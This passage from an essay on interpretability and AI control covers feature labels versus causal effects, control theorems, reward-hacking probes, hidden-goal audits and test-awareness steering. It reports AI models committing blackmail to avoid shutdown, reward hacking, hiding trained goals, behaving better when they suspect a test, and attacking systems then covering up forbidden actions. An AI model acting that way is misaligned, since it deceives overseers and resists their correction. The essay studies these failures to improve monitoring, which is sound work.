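A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes when the feature is active, not what it does to the output. Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. The same kinds of text activated them, and both directly favoured green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

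The features differed in which later features they connected to. The ineffective feature connected mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different kinds of information. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

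| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than chance with the descriptions researchers normally use. Connections improved its results, but it was still often wrong. Ten groups is also a very small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary.

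The distinction can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and amplified each in a scenario where the model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one made the model commit blackmail. Its connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to be involved in talking about it. A monitor that tracked one of the others could flag a conversation about desperate people and miss a case where the model acts on desperation.

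### Whether control requires a model

Two older theorems seem to show that nobody can control a system without a model of it. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published one of them, the good regulator theorem, in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator chooses an action for each state of a system, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by its entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always responds to the same state with the same action.

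To see why randomness doesn't help, suppose outcome A occurs in 60% of cases and outcome B in 20%, and the regulator can produce either in the remaining 20%. If it always produces A, the outcomes split 80 to 20, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it picks A or B with equal probability, they split 70 to 30, and the entropy rises to 0.88 bits.

Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule from states to actions a model, which is a very weak sense of the word. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it follows such a rule, although it contains no information about walls or weather. If one action is best in every state, even a device that always does the same thing counts as having a model. Predictable outcomes can also be bad, since a heater that keeps a bedroom at exactly 40 degrees achieves zero entropy.

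The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, sets a stronger requirement. It applies to linear systems affected by an outside signal of a known type, such as a constant push or a sine wave of known frequency. The controller must bring the error to zero, even after small changes to the system's parameters. Francis and Wonham proved that any such controller uses feedback from the error and contains a copy of the process that generates the outside signal.

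For a constant disturbance, that process is d(t+1) = d(t), and the copy is the running sum in an integral controller. The one-number example in the previous section had the error e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) + 0.1. A designer who knows the disturbance could cancel it with u(k) = 0.5e(k) + 0.1, and the error would go to zero. But if the correction has only 90% of its intended strength, the error settles at about 0.02. With an integral term, the error goes to zero in both cases.

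The copy represents the disturbance, not the system under control. For example, an integral controller in a chemical plant contains no model of the plant's chemistry. Its designer still has to know at least whether opening a valve raises or lowers the temperature, because with the wrong sign the controller would amplify the error.

Neither theorem requires a model that people can interpret. A change of coordinates could spread the running sum over hundreds of numbers in a neural network, and the controller would behave exactly as before. Both theorems are therefore compatible with Amo Alonso and Pavone's view that people can govern a system without fully understanding it.

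However, the engineers in the jet engine example knew which quantities to measure. Physics explains how turbine temperature relates to damage, but nobody has a comparable theory for toxicity or deception in a language model. So partial understanding can be enough for control only if it includes how the measured quantity relates to the harm.

One critic of interpretability doubts that even detailed knowledge of an advanced agent's internals would make it predictable. An ecosystem's future depends on so many interactions that there may be no faster way to learn what happens than to let it happen. The critic expects the same of agents acting in the world and prefers simple safety measures, such as limits on what an agent can do. This is a serious objection to forecasting an agent's behaviour from its weights, but a weaker objection to using a sensor, which only has to detect what is happening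 now.

### Sensors, causes and hidden aims

Companies already use interpretability in this more limited way. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task.

Internal measurements can also help find the cause of a failure. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning that had made it misbehave. They first selected the features whose activity had changed most, which narrows the search even if most of the model remains unexplained.

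The strongest argument for interpretability is that it can help uncover aims that a model does not reveal in its answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s paper highlights for March 2025 describe an experiment in which teams searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The team that had only ordinary access to the model's answers failed to find it. In a later comparison of eight techniques, examining the training data and examining sparse-autoencoder features worked best. The example is artificial because the researchers specifically trained the model to hide its goal. Having the model play characters less inclined to keep the secret was also promising, and it let researchers extract information without access to the model's internals.

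Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into harmful actions. The model took none of them, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by contrasting sentences as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often. With some directions, it also took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

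*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the original tests had measured the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. It puts the rate of misalignment at roughly 8%, close to the highest result. Anthropic interpreted the results more cautiously. Even the worst setting was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment does show that a score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, and that a rough direction in the activations was enough to find this out, without a detailed account of the mechanism.

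Sonnet 4.5's suspicion was visible in its output. For models whose suspicion isn't, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation.

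Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model's activations indicated awareness of a test that its text did not mention. However, the tool's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible one could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for understanding how AI systems work internally before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the most ambitious form of this goal by breaking models into readable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates more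 on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives two main reasons that bear on control. First, people may soon learn less from a model's answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to each incident, and they may not be able to find out from what the model wrote.

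Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is progressing well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues describe it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

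Both changes support the view that safety work can't wait for a full explanation and may not need one, but neither suggests that operators can do without looking inside the model. Anthropic's main argument is that outputs reveal less than they used to. In Kalman's terms, more of the relevant state is becoming unobservable, and an operator who relies only on prompts and answers would be the last to notice.

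A change of priorities also doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this view, earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of flaws in their design and in the tools for studying them. In one older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in an improved version 99 to 100% were. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it holds, the neurons themselves may be the readable coordinates researchers have been looking for, but the two green features suggest also testing whether a neuron's description predicts what happens when somebody changes the neuron.
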